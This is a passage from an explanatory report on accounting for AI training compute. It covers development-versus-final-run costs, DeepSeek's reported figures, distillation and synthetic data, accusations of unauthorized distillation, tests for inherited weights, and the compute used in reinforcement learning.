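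For commercial developers, the only published ratios are estimates from financial records. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, based on press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research figure was for a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled that figure. It also estimated that the final runs of models released up to March 2025 cost roughly $500 million in total. Most of this was for GPT-4.5, which it assumed had used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $400 million.

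The conclusion that most of the money went elsewhere doesn't depend on the two-year assumption. If research compute had cost only 1 billion dollars, the final runs' share would rise from about 10 to 12 percent. Nor does it depend on OpenAI's size. In their 2026 update, Denain and Wu applied a similar method to the stock-market filings of two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had spent 141 million and 216 million dollars on research compute. The table compares all the published ratios:

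| Developer | Measure | Final runs' share | Development per unit of final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2, earlier OLMo models | Electricity | 67 percent | 0.5 |
| MiniMax | Money | 22.6 percent | 3.4 |
| Ai2, Olmo 3 | GPU-hours | 17.8 percent | 4.6 |
| Z.ai | Money | 12.3 percent | 7.1 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Money | 9.6 percent | 9.4 |

The rows don't measure quite the same thing. For the three companies, "development" is what remains after subtracting the final runs, so it includes basic research, synthetic data and models they never released. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be about 12 percent.

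Morrison and colleagues expect the gap between development and final runs to be larger in FLOP because experiments use chips less efficiently. But less efficient use means fewer FLOP per GPU-hour, which would make the gap smaller. The effect seems modest in their data, since development took 82.2 percent of the GPU-hours and 80.9 percent of the electricity.

The ratio of total development compute to final-run compute varies, even between models from the same company. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total. It bases the second estimate on OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, which rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

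Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how much of it went to final runs.

### The "6 million dollar" model

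Many readers took the $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's final run as the cost of creating the model, although the report lists what the figure excludes right after giving it. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) says DeepSeek claimed to have trained a GPT-4-level model "for just $5.6 million" and links the perceived saving to a fall in technology stocks. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that DeepSeek showed the high costs of frontier models "were not technically necessary".

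Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts DeepSeek's figure in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* but objects to the comparisons people made with it. He points out that the billions US companies spend cover all their research, while the 6 million dollars covers one model. He says Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He also guesses that the cost of reaching a given quality falls about fourfold each year, which would make V3's cost roughly what one should expect. Amodei had reasons to play down a competitor's achievement, was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports, and doesn't give an exact cost for Sonnet. But DeepSeek's report also distinguishes the cost of one run from that of a research programme, so we don't have to rely on him for that point.

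SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. The firm also says the compressed attention design alone took several months of work and GPU time. The hardware estimate covers more than the development of V3. According to TechSpot's report on the analysis, DeepSeek shares its chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, and the two use them for research, trading and serving users.

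The published ratios give a rough idea of V3's development cost. Multiplying the final run's cost of 5.576 million dollars by 0.5 to 9.4 gives an additional 3 to 52 million dollars for development. Even 52 million is far below what SemiAnalysis thinks DeepSeek spent on chips. But the ratios come from four other organizations, and DeepSeek's own ratio could fall outside their range.

DeepSeek's figures can be used to compare final runs, and V3's final run took less than a tenth of the GPU-hours of Meta's largest Llama 3 model. Part of that saving came from V3's architecture, which DeepSeek had to develop first. A cheap final run can therefore be the result of expensive research, and the 5.576 million dollars is the cost of training V3 after that research was done.

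### Whether a model's figure should include it

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that regulators should count all the compute a developer uses while developing a system. Their main concern is that developers could exploit a narrower rule. For example, a developer might train ten full-size candidates with 5 × 10^24 FLOP each, release the best one and declare only 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of what the project used. They criticize earlier guidance from industry and the European Commission for exclusions that would allow this.

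The case for counting all development compute is strongest when the goal is to estimate what a project consumed. Morrison and colleagues attribute 4,251 tonnes of carbon emissions to Olmo 3, including 2,757 from development, and a failed run emits as much as a successful one of the same size. They recommend that developers publish at least a multiplier for development alongside the figures for the final runs.

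Dividing that total among models is harder. Ai2 spent 6.85 million GPU-hours on development for four Olmo 3 models. The final run of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 1.2 million GPU-hours, including the stages it shares with the other version of that size. Adding a quarter of the development hours brings the total to 2.9 million, and adding all of them brings it to 8.1 million. Either choice is defensible, but adding all the development hours to each of the four models would count them four times.

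Research that carries over between generations makes this worse. DeepSeek used its compressed attention in both V2 and V3. If it divided the compute spent developing that design among the models that use it, V2's figure would fall every time DeepSeek released another model with that design. Casper and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is inevitable, and suggest that policymakers may want to regulate developers or model families instead of single models.

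Another objection is that development compute doesn't enter the weights. The two developers in the earlier example end up with the same model, so a figure meant to indicate what the model can do should be the same for both. Casper and colleagues would exempt compute behind resources that a developer gets openly and for free, which would give the second developer a much lower figure than the first. That is reasonable for measuring effort but misleading as a guide to capability. The same problem arises with the developer who trains ten candidates. Picking the best of ten may help somewhat, but scaling laws predict that a single well-planned run with all 5 × 10^25 FLOP would produce a considerably better model.

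Casper and colleagues also propose that developers file itemized reports that calculate compute separately for each activity. If regulators adopted this, readers could use the compute of the final run to judge a model's capability and the total, including experiments, to judge the cost of the project.

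## Distillation teachers and synthetic data

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so part of what the teacher learned passes into the student's weights. This effect is more direct than that of an abandoned experiment, which can affect a released model only through the developer's choices. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 40 percent fewer parameters. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts its training compute at 3 percent of BERT's. An outsider who applied 6ND to DistilBERT would count only that 3 percent and leave out the compute used to train BERT.

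### What a student takes from a teacher

A teacher can supply output probabilities. At each position in a text, a language model gives every entry in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Ordinary training text shows only which token did come next. Suppose a sentence says that the capital of Australia is Canberra. The teacher might give Canberra 85 percent, Sydney 10 percent and everything else 5 percent, and a student trained to match these numbers also learns which wrong answers were plausible. In ordinary training the loss on this token is −ln q, where q is the student's probability for Canberra. In distillation it is

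−Σ p × ln q

summed over the whole vocabulary, where p is the teacher's probability for each entry and q is the student's. The teacher only has to read the text, which takes one forward pass, or two operations per active parameter per token.

A developer needs access to the teacher's internals to distill from its probabilities or inner activations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, uses access to help distinguish authorized from adversarial distillation in its *Issue Brief* (2026). Authorized distillation happens within a company or under a permissive licence, and can use either of these. In adversarial distillation, an outsider often has only the teacher's outputs and is often breaking the teacher's terms of use.

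A developer needs only the teacher's outputs to train a student on text that the teacher generated, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. Developers call this text synthetic data. The teacher uses two operations per active parameter for each token it generates and for each prompt token it processes.

A developer can also have the teacher rewrite existing text, for example by turning a web page into questions and answers. The facts come mostly from the original, and the teacher supplies the form. This takes about twice as much compute as generating new text from short prompts, because the teacher has to process each passage as well as generate a version of it.

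The last option is to start the student from another model's weights instead of random values. The student then begins with everything the older model learned in training, and the older model doesn't have to be run again.

The table gives the teacher's compute for each option, assuming the student needs 1 trillion tokens, the teacher has 100 billion active parameters, and the developer discards no data.

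| What the student gets | What the teacher does | Teacher's compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Reads 1 trillion tokens | 2 × 10^23 |
| New text | Writes 1 trillion tokens | 2 × 10^23 |
| Rewritten text | Reads 1 trillion tokens and writes 1 trillion | 4 × 10^23 |
| Starting weights | Nothing further | 0 |

### A student with 8 billion parameters

Developers usually discard much of a teacher's output because it contains errors, is repetitive or is too easy. Suppose the same teacher generates 4 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps 1 trillion to train a student with 8 billion parameters.

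- generating the text: 2 × (1 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^12) = 8 × 10^23 FLOP
- training the student: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP

Generation takes about 17 times as much compute as training the student. Prompts would add to this.

The gap in chip time is probably larger, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does. If the teacher ran at 10 percent of an H100's 16-bit peak, generating the text would take about 2.2 million GPU-hours, slightly more than OpenAI declared for gpt-oss-120b. Training the student at 35 percent of peak would take about 39,000 GPU-hours.

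Somebody also had to train the teacher. If it processed 15 trillion tokens, that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The compute behind the student now depends on what one includes:

| What the figure includes | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Student's training | 4.8 × 10^22 |
| And generating the 1 trillion tokens kept | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| And generating the 3 trillion tokens discarded | 8.5 × 10^23 |
| And training the teacher | 9.8 × 10^24 |

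The last figure is about 200 times the first and just under the European threshold of 10^25. Even with the student's weights and exact token count, an outsider could work out only the first row.

### Published cases

**Llama 4 Maverick.** Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. Meta distilled it from Behemoth, which had 288 billion active parameters. Behemoth was still training, so Meta did not release it with Maverick. Maverick learned from both Behemoth's output probabilities and the actual next tokens, in proportions that changed during training.

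A forward pass through Behemoth takes 576 billion operations per token, while training Maverick takes 102 billion, so separate teacher passes would have made up most of the student's training compute. Meta mostly avoided them by distilling while Behemoth was still in pretraining. Behemoth already had to process most of the text for its own training, so Meta ran additional passes only for new data added to the student's training mixture.

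The training mixture for the Llama 4 models contained more than 30 trillion tokens, although the announcement doesn't give a count for each model. If Maverick and its teacher, Behemoth, each processed 30 trillion, Maverick's own training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and Behemoth's about 5 × 10^25. The hardware figures support the order of magnitude of the Behemoth estimate. Meta reports 390 trillion operations per second on each of 32,000 GPUs while pretraining Behemoth, or 1.1 × 10^24 a day in total. At that speed, Behemoth's training would have passed 10^25 FLOP in just over nine days.

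**The DeepSeek-R1 distilled models.** DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3 and released it in January 2025 with six smaller models. It made the smaller models by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples, mostly written by R1. Each one therefore combines one developer's pretrained weights with training data from another developer's model.

If the samples averaged 5,000 tokens, training the 8-billion-parameter version on them once would take about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, and generating them would take about 3 × 10^20. Each is less than 0.1% of the compute used to pretrain either the Llama model it started from (about 7 × 10^23 FLOP) or V3 (3.3 × 10^24 FLOP).

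Microsoft trained Phi-4 on an unusually large share of synthetic data, much of it from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that generating that data took about 25 percent as much compute as pretraining Phi-4, and calls the model a relatively extreme example. The estimate is approximate because the compute per generated token depends on GPT-4o's size, which OpenAI hasn't published.

Ai2 used 4.9 million GPU-hours to generate synthetic data for Olmo 3, more than three times the total for the final runs, though the two jobs used different chips and the ratio in FLOP may be quite different. The American company Thinking Machines used other models, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for Inkling, according to a report relayed by Tom's Hardware in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

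Epoch AI's compute estimates include the pretraining of a base model but leave out synthetic data. An entry for the 8-billion-parameter R1 student would therefore cover Llama's training but not R1's.

### Accusations against Chinese developers

In the published cases the developers named their teachers. During 2026, American companies and agencies accused several Chinese developers of using teachers without permission.

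Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's requests asked Claude to grade answers, and others to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs. None of the three companies Anthropic named had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

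In April, a White House memo described "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, and the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. China called these accusations unfounded and described distillation as a common technique, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*.

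Individual experts also replied. After Anthropic accused Alibaba in June, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He attributed the claim to anxiety about losing technological dominance and said that distillation is widespread. That defends the method but doesn't address whether Alibaba used fraudulent accounts. In July, researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) made a more specific objection, pointing out that nobody had produced evidence that Moonshot distilled its Kimi K3 model.

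On 30 September, OpenAI again accused Moonshot of distilling its models, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* adds that OpenAI linked a core group of accounts to people connected with Moonshot, which had earlier denied developing its models through distillation. It also reports anonymous claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek trained their newest models on GPT-6 Astra outputs. Nobody has published the server logs or training data that would allow an independent check.

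Anthropic bases its attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and other account records. These can be good evidence that a company collected outputs, but they are weaker evidence that it trained a particular released model on them, although Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic also competes with these companies and argues in the same post for export controls on chips, so readers have reason to want to see the records themselves.

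Even if the accusations are right, the volume of text is small. Ten billion tokens is less than 0.1 percent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek-V3 processed in pretraining, and a teacher with 100 billion active parameters could generate them with 2 × 10^21 FLOP. But a small volume can still matter in post-training. Compared with the number of samples used to train the R1 distilled models, MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges are about 16 times as many, and DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 are less than a fifth as many. Including the compute used to generate this text would barely change any developer's total, while including the teacher's training compute could multiply it.

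### The distillation loophole

Distillation also lets a developer avoid a legal compute threshold using only its own models. A developer could train a teacher with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, keep it private, distil it into a student with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and publish the student as a model below the 10^25 threshold. Casper and colleagues call this the distillation loophole and propose closing it by counting the teacher's training compute as part of the student's.

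The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute recommends a narrower count that leaves out discarded versions of a model and the recomputation that saves memory during training. Casper and colleagues read it as leaving out teachers and synthetic data too, but the brief doesn't mention either.

The Forum's reasons can support either counting or excluding the teacher. The Forum excludes discarded versions because their information is "not explicitly included in the final model". A teacher's information does enter the student, through the targets or text it supplies, so by this reasoning the teacher would count. The 1 trillion tokens kept in the worked example would also count, but arguably not the 3 trillion discarded. But the Forum treats separately trained models as one model only if the developer has also trained them together. A teacher and student that never share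 a training run would therefore be two models, and the developer would report each one's compute separately. The Forum does count all the compute when a developer combines several trained models and trains the result further, so its rules come closer to covering inherited weights than teachers.

The Forum also accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5 percent. Synthetic data generation on the scale of Phi-4's uses too much compute to be left out under this allowance.

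A developer that buys access to a closed teacher model can't include the teacher's compute in the student's total, because it doesn't know the figure. Microsoft, for example, would have needed OpenAI to disclose GPT-4o's compute. Casper and colleagues' exemption for open and free resources also gives identical students very different totals. DeepSeek would have to count R1's training compute when it distils R1 into a small model, but another developer who downloads R1's weights and produces the same student would not.

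Epoch AI objects more generally that we know little about how much each kind of compute adds to a model's capabilities, so a sum of student, teacher and generation compute may not predict capability well either. One unit of compute spent on a good student may add more to capability than the same unit spent on its teacher.

### Where the chain of teachers should stop

Most teacher models were themselves trained partly on other models' output. If a count includes the teacher's training because the student benefits from it, then by the same reasoning it should include the training of the model that generated some of the teacher's data, and of any earlier models in the chain.

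The size of this problem depends on the order of the models. Suppose each generation uses three times the compute of the previous one and trains partly on its text:

| Model | Own training (FLOP) | With all earlier generations (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 |
| Second | 3 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 |
| Third | 9 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Small student of the third | 5 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^25 |

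Including the third model's ancestors adds 44 percent to its training compute. At this growth rate, the addition stays below 50 percent however long the chain is. The small student's total is 260 times the compute of its own training, and the third model accounts for about 70 percent of that total. In a chain like this, a developer could therefore capture most of the compute by counting only the largest teacher, without tracing the history further. This rule captures a smaller share if a student learns from several teachers of similar size.

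The third model also shows the drawback of long chains, because including its ancestors raises its total from below 10^25 to above it, even if the developer used them only to write a few billion tokens. One could instead assign the student a share of the teacher's training compute in proportion to the tokens it uses. If the 100-billion-parameter teacher wrote 40 trillion tokens in total, 4 trillion of them for the student, the student would be assigned 10 percent of the teacher's 9 × 10^24, or 9 × 10^23. But the student's figure would fall whenever the teacher wrote more text for somebody else. It would also be close to zero for the R1 distilled models, which gained a lot from few tokens.

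Web crawls contain text that people copied from chatbots, and no developer can say which models wrote it or how much there is. Models can also shape training data without writing the text. Meta used Llama models as judges to remove more than half of the fine-tuning data it had tagged as easy, and Moonshot used models to build practice environments for Kimi K2's post-training, including tasks and grading rules. A workable rule for counting other models' compute probably has to cover only models that a developer deliberately used to produce or score training material. The section on the law covers how far the EU's guidance goes. Text that a model generates during its own reinforcement learning raises separate issues.

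### Whether the weights reveal a teacher

Outsiders can often detect inherited weights. Two models that start from different random values end up with unrelated weights, even if they share a design and training data, as Schürholt and Borth found with digit classifiers. If corresponding matrices in two released models are strongly correlated, one model probably descends from the other, or both descend from a third.

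Comparing the padding rows of two models' embedding tables would be a particularly clean test of whether one descends from the other. If only weight decay changes these rows, they shrink without changing direction, so a descendant's rows should point in the same directions as its ancestor's. Two unrelated rows of 5,120 random numbers, the width of Qwen3.8-27B, typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.014 of zero, so unrelated models wouldn't produce 243 near-perfect matches by chance. If the developers generated both models' starting values with the same software and random seed, however, a match would prove only a common starting point.

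A developer who wants to hide the parent can disrupt a direct comparison by consistently reordering the rows and columns of the feed-forward matrices, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. A tester can get around this by matching up the units first, or by comparing quantities that don't depend on their order, such as singular values. Pruning removes part of the evidence, merging mixes several parents together, and long further training gradually weakens the resemblance. The test also needs the parent's weights, so it can't identify an unreleased parent.

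A positive result lets an outsider add the parent's declared or estimated compute to that of the further training, but it doesn't show how long the further training lasted.

Comparing weights cannot reveal the teacher of a student that started from random values and learned only from the teacher's outputs. There is no reason to expect the two models' weights to be similar, and the models may not have the same dimensions. Outsiders have to compare behaviour instead. For example, they can check whether the student shares the teacher's unusual phrases and rare mistakes, gives similar probabilities to the same continuations, or claims to be the teacher when asked its name.

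Similar outputs alone don't establish that one company trained on another's responses, as IBTimes UK points out. A model could pick up a chatbot's phrases, or even its name, from web pages where users had posted the chatbot's answers. Two models can make the same mistake because both were trained on the same source, and two students of one teacher will resemble each other even if neither trained on the other's outputs. Finding no resemblance is also only weak evidence against distillation, because a developer can filter out telltale phrases or have another model rewrite the text.

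Stronger evidence would require the teacher's developer to prepare in advance. For example, it could make the teacher slightly favour certain word choices according to a secret pattern, then test whether a suspected student has the same preference. Rewriting the teacher's text would weaken the pattern. Outsiders without the secret couldn't run the test, so they would have to trust a developer that may be accusing a competitor.

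No such test was possible for Maverick when Meta released it, because Behemoth was unavailable for comparison. Outsiders know that Behemoth was the teacher because Meta said so. But knowing the teacher isn't enough to work out how many tokens it wrote or how many of those the developer discarded. In the worked example, discarded tokens accounted for three quarters of the compute used for generation.

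## Compute spent on reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model trains on text that it generates itself, rather than on another model's text as in distillation. The model attempts a problem. A program or another model then scores the attempt, and an update makes successful attempts more likely. Developers use RL mostly after pretraining, to improve reasoning, coding and the use of tools. RL took a tiny share of their compute until about 2024, but for some recent models it may have taken at least as much as pretraining.

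### Generating, scoring and updating

DeepSeek describes a small example of reinforcement learning in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on its first major reasoning model. In each training step, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model received 32 questions and wrote 16 attempts at each, of up to 32,768 tokens per attempt. A scorer then judged all 512.

The update compares each attempt with the others on the same question by subtracting the group's average score from the attempt's score, a calculation given in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a later model. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so correct attempts get +0.75 and wrong ones get −0.25. The update makes the tokens in correct attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

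Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter, and the update takes six, as in pretraining. Scoring costs almost nothing when a program only has to compare a final answer with the correct one. The compute for RL is therefore roughly

C ≈ 8 × N × G

where N is the number of active parameters and G is the number of tokens the model generates.

Generation accounts for a quarter of these operations but a larger share of the GPU-hours, because GPUs run less efficiently when generating text than when updating the model. If they reached 10 percent of peak speed when generating and 35 percent when updating, generation would take slightly more than half of the GPU-hours.

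### When eight operations are too few

The figure of eight applies when the developer uses every attempt in exactly one update and scores it with a simple program. The table shows how the figure changes when these conditions don't hold. The last row gives operations per token that reaches the update.

| Training set-up | Operations per active parameter per token |
|---|---|
| Every attempt used once, simple scoring | 8 |
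| A second copy of the model also reads each attempt | 10 |
| A grader of the same size reads each attempt and writes an equally long assessment | 12 |
| Two updates on each attempt | 14 |
| Three of every four attempts discarded before the update | 14 |

The second copy is a reference model, an earlier version of the model being trained. DeepSeek's method penalizes the trained model for drifting too far from it, and measuring the drift takes an extra forward pass through the reference model. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, a weak penalty or none can work better in some subjects, such as mathematics.

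Developers use graders for tasks that have no single correct answer. For general tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2's training used a model that graded each response against a list of criteria written for that prompt.

When the developer discards some attempts, the number of operations per token depends on which tokens are counted. The 14 operations are for each token the developer keeps. The average over all generated tokens is only 3.5, because the discarded tokens never went through an update. An outsider who learns a token count for RL therefore needs to know whether it includes the discarded attempts.

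Updating several times on the same attempts is easy to confuse with splitting the attempts across several updates. In the 32-billion-parameter run, the model generated 8,192 attempts at a time, and DeepSeek split them into 16 batches, one per update. DeepSeek used each attempt in only one update, so the figure of eight is still correct.

Tasks with tools add tokens that the model reads but doesn't write, such as files and the results of commands. G should include these tokens because they also go through the model during both generation and the update. Long attempts take even more compute because of the comparisons between tokens. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, an announcement by the code editor company Cursor, mentions attempts that span hundreds of thousands of tokens. At such lengths, the comparisons can take more compute than the weight matrices unless the model uses sparse attention.

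Cursor also does a large amount of computing, mostly on CPUs, that a FLOP count would normally leave out. Its coding model works in virtual machines with full development environments, and *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes clusters that can manage hundreds of thousands of these machines at once.

### A hypothetical run

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 50 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens and then has it generate 5 trillion tokens in RL.

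- pretraining: 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP
- RL: 8 × (5 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

RL adds a third to the pretraining compute. At 14 operations per token instead of eight, it would add 58 percent.

RL produces text quickly. If a model makes 16 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, it generates 160,000 tokens per question, so it would reach 5 trillion tokens after about 31 million questions, including repeats. An outsider who knew the exact pretraining token count and applied 6ND would still miss a quarter of the model's total compute.

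### What developers have published

DeepSeek-V3 is a useful starting point because RL was still a small part of training compute. All of V3's post-training took about 0.2 percent as many GPU-hours as its pretraining. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* mentions that the post-training also distilled reasoning ability from models in the R1 series, but the reported hours don't appear to include training those models.

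**DeepSeek-R1.** DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model and reports using 147,000 H800-hours, which comes to 294,000 dollars at two dollars an hour. It spent 101,000 of those hours on R1-Zero, a sibling model, 41,000 on R1 itself and 5,000 on creating fine-tuning data. The total excludes V3's pretraining and preliminary experiments DeepSeek ran on A100 chips with a model of about 30 billion parameters. The 294,000 dollars therefore covers only turning an existing model into a reasoning model. Quoting it as the full cost of R1 repeats the mistake many readers made with V3's 5.576 million dollars.

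Converting those hours into operations is harder than it was for pretraining. At one third of the H800's 16-bit peak, R1-Zero's 101,000 hours would be about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A rough token count gives a much lower figure. DeepSeek's report tracks R1-Zero's behaviour past step 8,000, so this estimate assumes a run of 10,000 steps. It also assumes 512 attempts per step, as in the 32-billion-parameter run, and an average of 7,000 tokens per attempt, about the length of the mathematics and code samples that DeepSeek later collected for fine-tuning. That comes to 36 billion tokens, or about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP at eight operations per token for each active parameter. The chips would then have averaged 3 percent of peak, or perhaps 5 percent after adding the reference model and the comparisons between tokens.

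If those assumptions are roughly right, assuming the usual utilization of 30 to 50 percent overestimates R1-Zero's operations about tenfold. The same problem affects any model whose published GPU-hours mix pretraining and RL, which may include gpt-oss-120b. Utilization was also low during Ai2's RL training of Olmo 3, where the chips that updated the model sat idle about three quarters of the time.

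**DeepSeek-V3.2.** In December 2025, DeepSeek reported a post-training budget "exceeding 10%" of the pretraining cost. This figure is a minimum and covers all post-training, not just RL. DeepSeek doesn't say whether it measured GPU-hours, money or operations. If the 10% refers to V3's 2.664 million pretraining GPU-hours, the budget was at least 266,000 GPU-hours, nearly twice R1's total.

It's also unclear what DeepSeek counted. It first trained specialist models with RL in areas such as mathematics, programming and web search, then used their outputs to train the final model, which went through thousands of further RL steps. The specialists' compute counts as post-training only under a broad definition. DeepSeek also continued V3.2's pretraining on 944 billion tokens, about 6 percent of the number used in V3's original pretraining, to adapt the model to sparse attention.

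**Olmo 3.** Ai2 reports in *Olmo 3* (2025) that post-training took about nine days. It needed many tuning runs because the theory of RL is less developed than that of pretraining and good settings are hard to predict. Testing checkpoints also took a larger share of the compute than in pretraining, because reasoning models write long answers. These answers, too, are generated without being used to update the weights.

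**Grok 4.** xAI said in *Grok 4* (2025) that it had run RL "at pretraining scale" on its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, using over ten times as much compute as before. "Pretraining scale" could mean the same number of chips as in pretraining or the same number of operations, and xAI didn't say how many operations it used. According to R&D World, Elon Musk said at the launch that xAI had increased training tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4. If Grok 4 reused Grok 3's pretraining, as the announcement suggests, Musk's figure would mean that RL used nine times as much compute as all the training before it, well beyond "pretraining scale". Co-founder Jimmy Ba also claimed ten times the RL compute of any rival model, but rivals hadn't published the figures needed to check this.

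Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). If so, Cursor used about three times as much compute as went into the base.

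Cursor's share of the compute included continued pretraining as well as RL. Moonshot's congratulatory statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, credits Cursor with "continued pretraining & high-compute RL training", and Cursor's technical report describes both stages without giving the compute for either.

Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi checkpoint, and *Model Drop* (2026), from the newsletter Handy AI, puts Cursor's share of the compute at 85 percent. The two shares imply that Cursor's own compute almost doubled between the versions. Cursor says it used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5.

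The table converts these figures to a common scale. For Olmo 3, it uses the GPU-hours of the final runs in Ai2's later accounting.

| Model | What the figure covers | Compared with pretraining or the base model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | All post-training, in GPU-hours | 0.2 percent |
| DeepSeek-R1 | R1-Zero, R1 and data creation, in GPU-hours | 5.5 percent |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | All post-training, unit not stated | over 10 percent |
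| Olmo 3 | Fine-tuning, preference training and RL, in GPU-hours | 11 percent |
| Grok 4 | RL only, unit not stated | about 100 percent, on one reading |
| Composer 2 | Everything after the base model, including continued pretraining | about 300 percent |
| Composer 2.5 | Everything after the base model, including continued pretraining | about 570 percent |

DeepSeek's own figures show the upward trend, but the top and bottom of the table aren't directly comparable. Companies such as Cursor start from someone else's pretrained model and can spend nearly all their compute on specializing it. They also have a commercial reason to stress their own contribution. Cursor's share is well above the one-third threshold that the EU applies to modified models, which the next section explains.

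Some developers still do very little RL. The released version of the model in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* had only 40 RL steps, which took 1.4 percent of the GPU-hours the developers listed.

### Why parameter count and loss miss it

Like other further training, RL normally leaves every tensor shape unchanged, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 have the same parameter count. Composer 2's RL compute would be just as hard to estimate from its files. If Kimi K2.5 processed 15 trillion tokens in pretraining, a typical number for a large open model, 6ND gives 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Robinson's statement would put Composer 2's total at about 1.2 × 10^25, above the European threshold of 10^25.

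A scaling law for pretraining loss doesn't help estimate RL compute either, because RL trains the model to score well rather than to predict text that other people wrote. A model could get much better at competition mathematics while its loss on web pages stayed the same or got slightly worse, so the estimate of D would not rise.

RL affects benchmark scores, but the scores don't show how much RL a developer did. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes an agent that searches for information and writes research reports. It performed competitively with DR Tulu, an earlier agent of this kind, after 140 RL steps instead of 1,900, and its training cost about $1,700 instead of more than $30,000. The paper attributes this to a more detailed scoring method, which gave the model more to learn from each attempt. It also notes that GPU-hours depend partly on how quickly the search system responds, so two developers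 could do the same training and report different hours.

A model's score after RL also depends on the quality of its base model. Cursor's team gave copies of a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of continued pretraining on code, then put each through the same short fine-tuning and RL run. Versions with a lower loss on Cursor's code before RL did better after it. A model could therefore score higher because it started from a better base model, without any additional RL.

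Outsiders can sometimes estimate the compute used for RL from a developer's paper. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) estimates the compute of the RL methods it compares from published GPU counts and training times where available, and otherwise from the hardware, the attempts per step and the number of steps in the published training curves. RL training for one 4-billion-parameter model took about two days on 32 H100 chips, or 1,536 GPU-hours. These inputs all came from the developers' publications or code, not from the weights.

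### Comparing the base model with the final one

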